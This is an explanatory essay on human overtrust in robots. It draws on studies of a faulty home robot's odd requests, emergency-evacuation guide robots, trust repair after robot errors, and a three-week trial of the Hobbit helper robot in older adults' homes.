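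People could also learn little about the requests from the robot's faults. A robot that turns the wrong way navigates badly, but its owner may still have told it to get rid of the letters. A participant who gave the robot a low score for reliability and then threw the letters away may have been judging two different abilities rather than contradicting herself. People should judge abilities separately if their trust is to be specific to the task.

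### Why people complied

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted the participants' own explanations. They classed the answers of 26 of the 40 participants as "autopilot". Another 8 referred to being in an experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and 6 expressed regret. The "autopilot" label describes what people did more than it explains why. One participant thought a request odd but "did not question the decision, followed instructions", which somebody could do out of trust, good manners or obedience to the university.

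The best-supported explanation is that people believed the experimenter had approved the requests. Some brought up the experiment without being asked about it directly, so others may have had it in mind too. Some mentioned Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher who had programmed it. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, describes a small, simplified version of the experiment that students at Carnegie Mellon University ran later. Participants with the faultier robots often looked to the people running the study for confirmation before a risky task.

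People will do a lot in a laboratory because a researcher seems to want it. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports that all but three people agreed to hit a robot with a mallet, including some who did not want to. Their reasons included authority, the belief that hitting the robot was a necessary part of the experiment, and curiosity about how a "shatterproof" robot would break. Robots have some authority too. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people who asked to stop a visual search task kept going for up to 11 minutes when a robot coach urged them to continue, though they complied less with robots than with a human coach.

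Low stakes are harder to rule out. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, report that a reviewer of the original paper objected that trust requires people to have something at stake. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment, and participants know that a university is looking after them. But if people had thought that nothing in the house was real, they would have had no reason to hesitate over requests they couldn't undo, so the effect of reversibility suggests that some of them took the consequences seriously. That evidence is limited, because the four requests also differed in how strange they were, whether they threatened property or privacy, and when they came in the visit.

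Curiosity played a part. Some participants said afterwards that they would have done anything the robot asked because the novelty absorbed them completely. Each participant met the robot only once, so nobody knows whether they would still have poured the juice after living with it for a month.

There is less direct evidence for politeness, which was not one of the categories Salem and colleagues used. It is still plausible, since the participants were guests in somebody's home and people can be polite to robots. The University of Bristol's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes an experiment in which BERT2, a humanoid robot, helped people make an omelette, and reports that users may even lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings.

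Salem's design cannot separate these explanations because only the robot made the requests. Giving some participants the same four requests in a note on the table would have helped show whether the robot itself affected compliance. Without a comparison of that kind, nobody can tell how much of the 89.4% compliance came from trust in the robot, deference to the university, manners or curiosity.

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, tried asking people why they would comply, without first mentioning trust. In one of their three studies, 50 people answered questions online about imagined encounters with an unfamiliar robot. Some of them also changed their answers when they learned that a specialist, such as a security guard, had deployed it:

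| Robot's request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over some identification | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 32% | 44% |

Each 12-point increase represents only six people, but the increases fit the idea that people respond partly to who is responsible for the robot. One participant pointed out that the robot could be lying about who that is. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that the identification request is the best test of trust, because the person has something to lose and a real choice. Someone in a burning building, by contrast, may feel they have no choice.

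These answers may not predict what people would actually do. In another of the three studies, people watched videos of the robots, and 66% or 88% said they would unplug the cable, depending on which robot asked. Most also said they would refuse to hand over identification, whereas most of Salem's participants logged in to somebody else's account. Salem's participants may have guarded a friend's privacy less carefully than their own, or found it harder to refuse a robot in the room than one on a screen.

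Salem and colleagues thought that people who did not know they were in an experiment could provide better evidence, but doubted that anyone could get ethical approval to study them. Serena Booth, a student at Harvard, came close to running such a study. According to the robotics website Robohub, she placed a wheeled robot outside student residences for a month, controlled it remotely and had it ask people to let it in. When the robot appeared to be delivering cookies, people who were alone let it in 76% of the time. No experimenter was there to reassure them, so deference to a researcher can't fully explain why people comply with robots. However, the cookies gave the robot a believable reason to be there, and holding a door takes little effort.

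*A Matter of Height* (2025) uses a design that partly solves the problem in the laboratory. The researchers tell participants that the experiment is over. While the participants wait for their credits, a robot comes in and invites them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. They can refuse, and helping takes time. The number of questions they agree to answer is also a finer measure than a yes or no, which is useful when nearly everybody says yes.

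### Small errors and serious ones

Salem's robot made mild mistakes, such as a wrong turn, that a person can easily overlook. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi and colleagues studied whether people react differently when a robot's error could do serious harm, such as starting a fire while making tea or opening the door to a thief. Staging such errors would have been unsafe, so 154 people followed a virtual robot through an interactive storyboard, and only the six people mentioned earlier met a physical one.

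The evidence that severe and early errors damage trust the most therefore comes mainly from people's responses to a story. It still makes sense to react more strongly to severe errors. A robot that leaves a pan on the stove and one that drops a magazine have each failed once, but the first has also shown how much harm a failure can do. Models that only count successes and failures, such as Guo and Yang's, ignore this difference unless they give serious failures more weight.

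Research on trust in websites seems to suggest the opposite. Salem and colleagues cite a 2003 paper in which Corritore and colleagues argued that many small errors do more lasting damage to trust than one large error. Both views could be right. If Maria's robot drops ten magazines in a fortnight, she learns that it often fails. She learns little about how often it fails from one burnt pan, but she has good reason to keep the robot out of the kitchen.

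The cause of an error may matter less than its consequences. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, compared technical failures with bad decisions in two laboratory studies with 160 people in total. In one study, people filled in a questionnaire after a robot guided them through building a toy car. In the other, the researchers used the distance between person and robot as a sign of trust. Errors had a weak effect on trust, and the type of error made no significant difference. The researchers doubt that short laboratory encounters can measure trust well, partly because participants may be rating the person who programmed the robot rather than the robot.

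In earlier work that Salem and colleagues describe, a humanoid robot that occasionally made the wrong gesture seemed more human and more likeable than one that made no mistakes. People can therefore like a robot more when it is less reliable, which is a good reason not to use liking as a measure of trust.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

*Trust repair* is what a robot does after a failure to regain a person's trust. Suppose Maria's robot brings the wrong box of tablets. It could respond in several ways, which differ in how much they tell her about the next trip to the kitchen:

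| Repair | The robot's response | What Maria learns about the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Says it is sorry for bringing the wrong box | Only that it has registered the mistake |
| Denial | Says that somebody had swapped the boxes | If true, that the failure was not the robot's fault |
| Explanation | Says that its camera cannot read labels in dim light | When to expect another failure |
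| Promise | Says it will bring the right box next time | Nothing until next time |
| Visible improvement | Goes back and brings the right box | That it can do the task, at least once |

People often respond well to an apology from a robot. In the omelette experiment, a robot called BERT2 passed people eggs, salt and oil, and dropped a polystyrene egg. Most users preferred a version that communicated with them to a more efficient one that made fewer mistakes, even though the communicative version took 50% longer to finish, according to Robohub. They reacted well to its apology and especially to its sad face. But people may prefer a pleasant robot without being willing to depend on it.

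A December 2025 experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how much trust recovered after a robot failed. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. It fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. After a success it showed a happy face. After a planned failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage, and their average before working with the robot was 65.3.

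| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

After the apology, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how pleasant and communicative they found the robot. In the fetching task, those ratings rose to the high 70s, above where they had started. Ratings of competence and consistency, which had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s.

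Even that partial recovery in rated competence is odd, because the robot did no further work between the two ratings and only made a sad face and said sorry. The experiment also had no group that saw the failure without the apology, so some of the lost trust might have returned anyway once people got over their annoyance.

The apology did not help everybody. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather the robot acted immediately than apologised. Five people are too few to support a general rule, but designers should not assume that an apology is harmless.

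The share of students who said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, at the University of Michigan, ran an experiment in which a robot co-worker made three mistakes. According to Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'*, the robot tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, and none of them worked after the third mistake. The University of Michigan School of Information quotes Robert's more cautious conclusion that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs, which would allow for a partial recovery like the one the Virginia Tech students showed.

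Esterwood and Robert treat the result as a sign that robots need better repair strategies, but it could also be a sign of people's good judgement. Before the first mistake, people trusted the robot without knowing that it would fail three times. If an apology had fully restored their trust, they would have been ignoring the best evidence they had about how well the robot works.

Visible improvement avoids this problem because the person sees new evidence. Flook and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a robot was more intelligent after it tried to correct a mistake, but only if the correction succeeded. *A matter of consequences* describes a study by Aroyo and colleagues in which iCub, a humanoid robot, recovered from mechanical faults by itself and was open about them. The faults did not reduce trust, but the openness made people rate the interaction as worse.

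### When repair makes calibration worse

Whether an apology helps Maria depends on the robot's actual reliability, which she can't learn from the apology. In the earlier example, a correct fetch of her heart tablets was worth 10 and a wrong one was worth −40, so relying on the robot made sense only above 80% reliability. Suppose the wrong box lowers her estimate of its reliability to 65%, and she stops using it for tablets. The robot's sad face and promise then raise her estimate to 85%, and she starts again.

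Whether the repair helps her depends on the robot's true reliability, even if the robot says and does the same things. If its reliability is 90%, she gains an average of 5 from each fetch, which she would have missed because of one unlucky failure. If it is 70%, she now loses an average of 5 on each fetch and was better off when she distrusted the robot.

Trust repair makes calibration worse when it raises trust above what the robot's abilities justify, and a robot that fails often has the most occasions to attempt it. Promises are especially risky because a program can make them whether or not anybody has fixed the fault. A false denial is worse still, since it leads Maria to blame somebody else for the robot's failure. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair a person's trust. This would rule out most apologies that come with a promise to do better,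 unless the robot can verify that it will.

An explanation that the camera works poorly in dim light may lead Maria to trust the robot more by day and less by night. This can improve the calibration of her trust without raising its average level. An experimenter who measured only the average would then record a failed repair. Most experiments on trust repair have this problem, because they measure how much trust returns and not whether it should.

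An apology can still be useful if it persuades Maria to let the robot try again with something unimportant, because she won't see any improvement while it stands idle. She could send it for a magazine a few times, or have it bring the tablets and check the label herself. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly recommends that robots on building sites pair an apology with a corrective action and, after two failures, ask a person to confirm their work before continuing.

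Salem's participants showed that people may keep complying with a robot after their trust in it has fallen, and none of these repairs addresses that problem. Salem and colleagues give the example of a person with dementia whose malfunctioning robot reminds her several times to take the same dose. She might tell a researcher that the robot is unreliable and still take the tablets each time it reminds her. A dispenser that releases each dose only once would protect her, while lowering her trust in the robot might not.

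## The emergency guide robot: following a machine that has just failed

Pouring orange juice into a plant at a robot's request doesn't harm the person pouring, but following a robot's wrong instruction in a building fire could be fatal. When an alarm sounds, people often stay where they are, and those who leave sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. A robot in the corridor could direct them to a better route if they were willing to follow it. Researchers at Georgia Tech wanted to know whether people would follow a robot that had just got lost.

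### The walk, the smoke and the choice

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) presents the experiment, which Paul Robinette ran for his doctorate with Alan Wagner, Ayanna Howard and others. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that participants were paid $10 and did not know the study concerned emergencies. A brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room, while a hidden researcher steered it. In the main experiment, the robot went straight there for 13 of the 26 participants, but for the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

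The participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through, which had exit signs, was in a different direction.

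All 26 followed the robot. Most of those who had been through the detour said they had noticed the mistake. The total may leave out two people who did not follow. According to Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, 30 people started the main experiment, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others stayed in the room.

Thirteen people are enough to rule out a large effect of the detour but not a small one. The chance of all 13 following the robot would have been about 1 in 8,000 if the detour had made half of all people refuse, and about 5% if it had made one in five refuse.

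### A broken robot and a dark room

Another 16 people took part in three small follow-ups, bringing the total to 42. In the slide presentation *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner calls these conditions "broken robot", "immobilized robot" and "incorrect guidance". For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

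In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo Australia reports that two of the six participants squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. Subtracting the other groups' results from these totals gives the combined result for the broken and immobilized robots.

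| Condition | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the conference room | 13 | All followed |
| Detour on the way | 13 | All followed |
| Broken or immobilized robot | 10 | Nine followed, one took the marked exit |
| Robot pointing to a dark, blocked room | 6 | Two went in, two waited with the robot, two took the marked exit |

The dark room attracted the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence in the table. The 2016 paper's summary is correct that most people did not leave the way they had come in, but half of that majority stayed where they were, and only two people tried to enter the room.

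### Why they followed

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure that people under time pressure were inclined to obey. A label on its side identified it as an emergency guide. Wagner thought that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Participants could also have judged that a robot that got lost on the way to a meeting might still have the locations of the fire exits programmed into it.

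Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, consider another explanation, in which trust plays little part. Many participants did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Stress may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious way out, where the robot was pointing. The researchers define trust as requiring a choice between depending on somebody and not depending on them, so a person who saw only one route was not trusting the robot in that sense. When asked, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done.

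Some people in Booth's dormitory study complied with a robot they clearly did not trust. Of the 15 who thought the robot asking to be let in might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

If the participants did trust the robot, whether they trusted it too much depends on what they believed about the marked exit. Suppose a quick escape is worth 10 and being led the wrong way is worth −40. If the marked exit is almost certainly clear, choosing it is worth perhaps 9, and by the earlier threshold formula the robot would have to be right 98% of the time to be worth following. If the smoke suggests that the marked exit lies towards the fire, choosing it might be worth −10, and the threshold falls to 60%. The smoke was in the hallway participants had entered through, so they had some reason to go another way. Entering the dark room, which had no visible exit, is harder to defend.

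### How far a staged fire can be trusted

Most of the participants were college students recruited at a technical university. They may think better of robots than other people do, and they could all walk quickly to either exit.

The hidden operator is a smaller problem for the main finding, because people act on what they believe about a robot, whoever is steering it. But an autonomous robot in a smoky corridor would make unscripted mistakes, and people might react to those differently. Some participants may also have guessed that a researcher was in control, in which case they were following the researcher.

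Many participants did not find the emergency convincing and gave it low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, although people did report more confusion. Some dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Participants followed the robot whether or not they thought the emergency was realistic. This suggests that stress was not the whole explanation, and makes it more likely that people were going along with the university, as they may have done with Salem's faulty robot.

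The experiment also did not compare the robot with a human guide or a sign. If all 26 participants would also have followed a lit arrow, the result shows how people respond to conspicuous directions in smoke, rather than anything specific to robots. Evacuees usually prefer the door they know, which suggests that the robot had some influence, but a person in a high-visibility vest might have had as much.

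### Why simulated robots lost their followers

The result surprised the researchers partly because their own simulations had suggested the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people recruited online to find their way out of a virtual maze. Before starting, each person chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either took a roundabout route of up to 90 seconds or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants chose again before a second maze.

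Self-reported trust was 53% lower after poor guidance, and it correlated strongly (0.745) with people's decisions about whether to use the robot. According to Wagner and colleagues, one failure reduced following by 50% when participants had to get out in time for their character to survive, but by only 30% when they were hurrying for a cash bonus. Some of those hurrying for the bonus no longer trusted the robot but thought a bad guide was better than none.

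Even in the maze, people could be slow to recognise a failure. In pilot tests, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again.

A later simulation resembled the physical experiment much more closely. A robot met each participant at the entrance of a virtual office, got lost on the way to a meeting room, and reappeared when an emergency began. Its mistake still greatly reduced how much participants trusted it and how often they followed it. Using a maze instead of an office therefore cannot alone explain why the simulated and physical results differed.

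One possible reason is that a question on a screen prompts people to consider whether they want a guide, while in the corridor nobody asked them and the robot was already pointing. The people at their computers were also in no physical danger and had no smoke to distract them from what they remembered about the robot.

Physical presence may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video from another room. People who have come to a university building may defer to the staff more than people at home do. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference kept people following the robot.

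### Crowds and explanations

Wagner continued this work at Pennsylvania State University. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) used a simulation with 480 online participants to test what happens when other people leave by a different exit. In some conditions, one robot led the participant out. In others, robots stood at junctions and each pointed to the next. Half the participants saw a crowd of animated figures running the other way, and half had earlier followed the robot on a figure-eight detour around an office.

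| Robot's behaviour | Followed with no crowd | Followed with a crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the way after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Points the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points the way after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

The mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by 33 when there was one. People seem to have acted more on the robot's poor record when they could see an alternative. This fits the suggestion that many participants in the 2016 experiment followed the robot because they had not noticed the other exit. But a crowd is also evidence about where to go, since the people in it might know something about the fire.

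In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used the same virtual office to test whether a robot that had already made a mistake could, by explaining itself, persuade people to follow it again instead of the crowd. Each of four groups of about 60 people saw a different message. The comparison figure for a silent robot came from the earlier study.

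| Robot's message | Followed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A polite request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. The third message was modelled on a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Here the effect of the empty reason was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the effect of the word "emergency", which persuaded about four more people out of 60. This is weak support for the idea that the label on the 2016 robot made people follow it.

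The most persuasive message was false, because both exits were equally far away. Participants could not check it, and the robot's record gave them little reason to believe it. An explanation can therefore increase overtrust as easily as it can correct undertrust. In a second experiment with 120 people, a much longer explanation was no more persuasive and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

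### Back to physical robots, and into virtual reality

The simulations again underestimated how readily people follow a real robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% of participants across all conditions followed. Some participants met a series of robots and got out faster than those with a single guide. Few people had followed a series of robots in simulation, but given the high overall rate, a far larger share must have done so in the physical experiment.

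None of this shows what people would do if a real crowd ran the other way. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans to test that with actors who ignore the robot, and to run trials in which the robot changes its directions midway or tells people to shelter in place.

Physical evacuations are expensive to stage, so it would help to know whether people behave more realistically with a virtual-reality headset than with a computer screen. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered test, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. They rebuilt an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them past nearby, familiar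 exits to a distant one. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical experiment.

This suggests that the earlier simulations were misleading partly because they were not immersive enough. However, the study's procedure resembles that of Penn State's 2023 experiment, and its abstract mentions no mistake by the robot before the alarm. The study therefore does not replicate the central finding of 2016, when Georgia Tech students followed a robot that had just failed, or show whether people in a headset would do the same.

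### Older people

Almost all of this evidence comes from younger adults. The 2016 participants were mostly students, and the average age in the online studies that reported one was between 31 and 38. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, lists age and disability among the factors that could affect an evacuation, and notes that poor health can make it harder to leave and to understand a robot's directions. The experimental work comes closest to addressing older people in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard's early simulation with 15 volunteers, which cites research on how well people in assisted living can see exit signs.

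Older people might follow the robot more or less often than these results suggest. Maria, who walks with a frame, would find it harder to turn back if the robot led her the wrong way, so she has more reason to be cautious. But if she could not read the exit sign through the smoke, she would have less information to check the robot's directions against. In a care home she might ignore the robot and wait for the staff, as residents may have been told to do.

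### Preventing overtrust

After the 2016 experiment, Wagner said the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much. Researchers have since proposed several answers, but none of the evacuation experiments described here shows that a method for reducing overtrust works.

The simplest method is to warn people. In follow-up experiments at Georgia Tech, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and most people followed it anyway. That warning came well before the alarm, which may have been the wrong time. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust a robot in a simulated evacuation with 319 people. These worked when the robot gave them while asking people to follow it again, but not when it gave them straight after its mistake. A warning might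 also work best when people are deciding whether to follow. The Georgia Tech researchers hoped to study how robots could show how much people should trust them. For example, a robot that had lost track of its position could stop pointing and light up the nearest exit sign instead.

A robot could also try to detect and respond to overtrust. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, another Georgia Tech project, used a problem-solving task and simulated driving to develop a model that predicts whether people under time pressure will take a robot's advice. The model's predictions are less accurate when the robot makes mistakes, which is when an evacuation robot would need them most.

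Better maintenance would reduce the harm without changing how much people trust the robots. Wagner's review recommends testing evacuation robots every year, as building managers do with other emergency equipment, because a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that addresses several weaknesses of the original. A robot shows participants round a university building, makes two obvious navigation errors, and then gives bad advice during a simulated shooting. Before the attack, it reminds them that they are free to go anywhere and that any visible exit will work. In a comparison condition, the robot shuts itself down when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues want to use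 the results to reduce overtrust through training and better design, but the paper tests neither.

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) goes further and argues for robots that keep out of evacuees' way and do not guide them at all. Its reasons include overtrust and legal liability. Such a robot cannot lead anyone into a dark room, but it also cannot help someone heading for a blocked exit.

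## Hobbit: a helper robot left for three weeks in older people's homes

Eighteen older people each lived with Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, for about three weeks and could use it or ignore it as they liked. Unlike participants in the evacuation experiments, who met a robot only once, they had time to find out what they could depend on it for. The robot also had to operate around their carpets, naps and visitors.

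### The robot and the trial

Hobbit came out of a European Union research project to help older people keep living alone. The designers concentrated on preventing and detecting falls because falls are the main reason people move into care facilities, according to *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016). The robot could pick things up off the floor, carry objects on a tray, and learn to recognise a person's belongings and look for them. Every three hours it left its charging dock to check on the user, and if the user didn't answer, it telephoned relatives or neighbours. It also gave reminders, led exercises, and played music and games. People controlled it by touch screen, speech, gestures or call buttons around the home.

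Hobbit was 125 cm tall and 56 cm across at its widest point. Its parts cost about 16,000 euros. To save money, the designers used depth cameras instead of laser scanners.

The fullest account of the trial is a doctoral thesis by Bajones (2023), *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*. Between April and August 2015, the researchers rotated five robots through seven homes in Austria, seven in Sweden and four in Greece. The participants were 16 women and two men aged 75 to 90. All lived alone, had at least a moderate problem with sight, hearing or movement, and had either fallen in the past two years or worried about falling. Earlier trials of home robots had mostly followed a script or a daily list of tasks, but this one had neither.

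The usual total is 371 days, but the thesis's table of faults adds up to 374: 268 days with the robots in use, 75 with them switched off, and 31 spent introducing them. Some results cover 16 households because the researchers excluded two people with missing data from the statistical analysis.

### What people hoped for

The project had earlier asked 113 older people (average age 76) what they would want from a home robot. Among those who answered each question, 87% wanted it to search for things, 86% to pick objects up off the floor, 79% to fetch things and 78% to remind them of appointments. A robot that could call for help would make 86% feel safe. Only eight of 112 people (7%) found the idea of a robot at home frightening.

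Fear was therefore not much of an obstacle, at least to accepting the idea of a helper robot. The survey could not show whether people would like the robot the project could build. In other studies, people most want a robot that cleans, and one woman who saw Hobbit turned it down at once: "I do not need this robot, it cannot clean windows."

The people in the trial also had high hopes. Before the robot arrived, they expected it to be something like a friend or a pet and to support them. By the middle of the trial, they tended to disagree with both descriptions.

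### Scores before, during and after

Participants answered questionnaires before the trial, on about day 11, at the end, and a week after the robot had gone. These are the median scores of the 16 people in the analysis:

| Measure | Before | Day 11 | End | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling at home (7 to 28) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Confidence in coping with problems (10 to 40) | 31 | 30.5 | 31 | 30 |
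| Negative attitude to interacting with robots (up to 30) | 13 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Negative attitude to robots' social influence (up to 25) | 14 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 15 |
| Negative attitude to emotions in interaction with robots (up to 15) | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11 |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant change (p = 0.027). Ten people became more negative on that measure and two became more positive. Bajones concludes that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety, but the evidence for this is weak. A person can become more negative about emotions between people and robots without feeling anxious. With three attitude scales to test, there was also about an 8% probability that at least one would reach this level by chance. Vincze and colleagues, writing about the same trial, report that attitudes were generally positive and did not change.

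The fear-of-falling score had little room to improve because 14 of the 16 people began with scores that count as no concern about falling. The median might have stayed the same even if the robot had made everybody safer. In the interviews, which are more informative here, all the participants said that Hobbit did not make them feel safer at home, although all but one considered it safe to have around.

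The researchers did not use a trust questionnaire, so any evidence about trust has to come from what people said in interviews and what they did with the robot.

### What they used and what they left alone

People mostly used the commands that moved the robot. Of the 18 participants, 17 said they often called it over, 17 said they often sent it to recharge and 15 said they often sent it to a particular place. Twelve often used the entertainment functions. Only four often asked it to pick something up, although this was one of the most popular functions in the survey.

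Use varied widely between homes, with 349 logged calls to the robot in one Austrian home and six in one Swedish home. Eight participants said they had used the function for fetching a learned object, but the logs contain such a command in only five homes. Missing data may explain some of this gap, since the researchers recovered fewer valid logs later in the trials.

In Sweden, the researchers also visited to watch people use the robot and asked them to keep diaries. In *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (2017), Frennert, Eftring and Östlund found that what the seven Swedish women said about the robot differed from what they did with it. The women praised the idea of having radio, games, audiobooks and the internet in one place, but went on using their own televisions and computers. They used Hobbit mainly to show it to visitors. When alone, they tried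 it every day or every few days because they thought the researchers expected them to.

One visit shows why nobody made the arm part of their routine. A retired engineer put her glasses case on the floor and told the robot to pick it up. She had to stand two metres away and point. After about 30 seconds the robot said it had seen her gesture, and 15 seconds later it said it had found the case. It moved closer, looked down and said it could not detect an object. She moved the case to where the robot seemed to be looking and waited another minute. Then she sent the robot back to its dock and picked up the case with her own hand-held reaching tool.

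Most of the Swedish participants already owned a gripper like this, so the robot had to succeed more often to be worth using. Suppose a successful pick-up is worth 10 and a failed one loses 5 in wasted time. For somebody with no other way to reach the floor, the earlier threshold formula makes the robot worth using if it succeeds more than 33% of the time. For somebody with a gripper worth 9, the robot has to succeed more than 93% of the time. A robot that picks things up for most people most of the time could still go unused in homes that have a gripper.

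### Which failures people put up with

Vincze and Bajones, two of the engineers, write in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that users accepted navigation that succeeded 98% of the time, but not a robot that failed to detect objects half the time.

The daily record of faults in the thesis looks much worse than 98%. It divides the 268 days of use into days when a function worked, worked only partly or did not work at all. (The thesis's own percentages are higher than those below because they count a partly working day as half a working day.)

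| Function | Days fully working | Used it often or sometimes | Said it worked well | Said it worked badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming when called | 72% | 18 of 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Going to a chosen place | 68% | 17 | 15 | 1 |
| Reminders | 7% | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Picking up an object | 5% | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Following the user | 15% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Fetching a learned object | 0% | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The two figures for navigation can both be right. For each day of use, the logs contain about 21 calls, go-to commands and trips to the charger combined. If each trip has a 98% chance of success, a day with 21 trips has about a 65% chance of passing without a failure, which is close to the 68% in the table. The calculation is rough, because people cancelled many of these commands before the robot arrived. But it suggests that people could meet a navigation failure every third day and still say that the robot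 moved around well.

Failed trips are also easy to forgive, because the person sees at once that the robot is stuck and loses only a little time. Picking up objects was slow even when it worked, and failure left the object on the floor. People started 592 pick-ups and cancelled 543 of them, or 92%, compared with 36% of go-to commands. A cancellation doesn't always mean that somebody gave up, because the logs also count a command as cancelled when another one interrupts it.

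People's opinions of the reminders are harder to explain. The reminders worked fully on only 18 of the 268 days, yet six people said they worked well and only three said they worked badly. If the robot fails to give a reminder, the person may never know it was due, but they can easily see when the arm has failed to pick up a glasses case. People may therefore overtrust the reminders more easily than the arm, and missing a dose of medicine could harm them more than a failed pickup.

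The robots triggered 555 emergency alarms, about two per day of use, but no real emergency happened in any home. Some alarms came during the exercise programme, when the robot mistook arm movements for the gesture that calls for help. By comparison, Maria's imagined fall detector gave seven false alarms a year.

Despite all this, people wanted the arm. In a study of what they would pay for, more than half chose an arm over a cheaper Hobbit without one, even when the arm cost as much as the basic wheeled robot, about 3,000 euros. A person can value what an arm would do but decline to use one that seldom does it, so asking people whether they want a function is a poor way to find out whether they will accept the robot that provides it.

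### A robot can work and still be unpredictable

Only one person ended the trial, because of the robot's unexplained movements rather than a failed task. According to Vincze and Bajones, the robot moved out of its dock for no apparent reason, and when it did so a second time, the user no longer felt safe.

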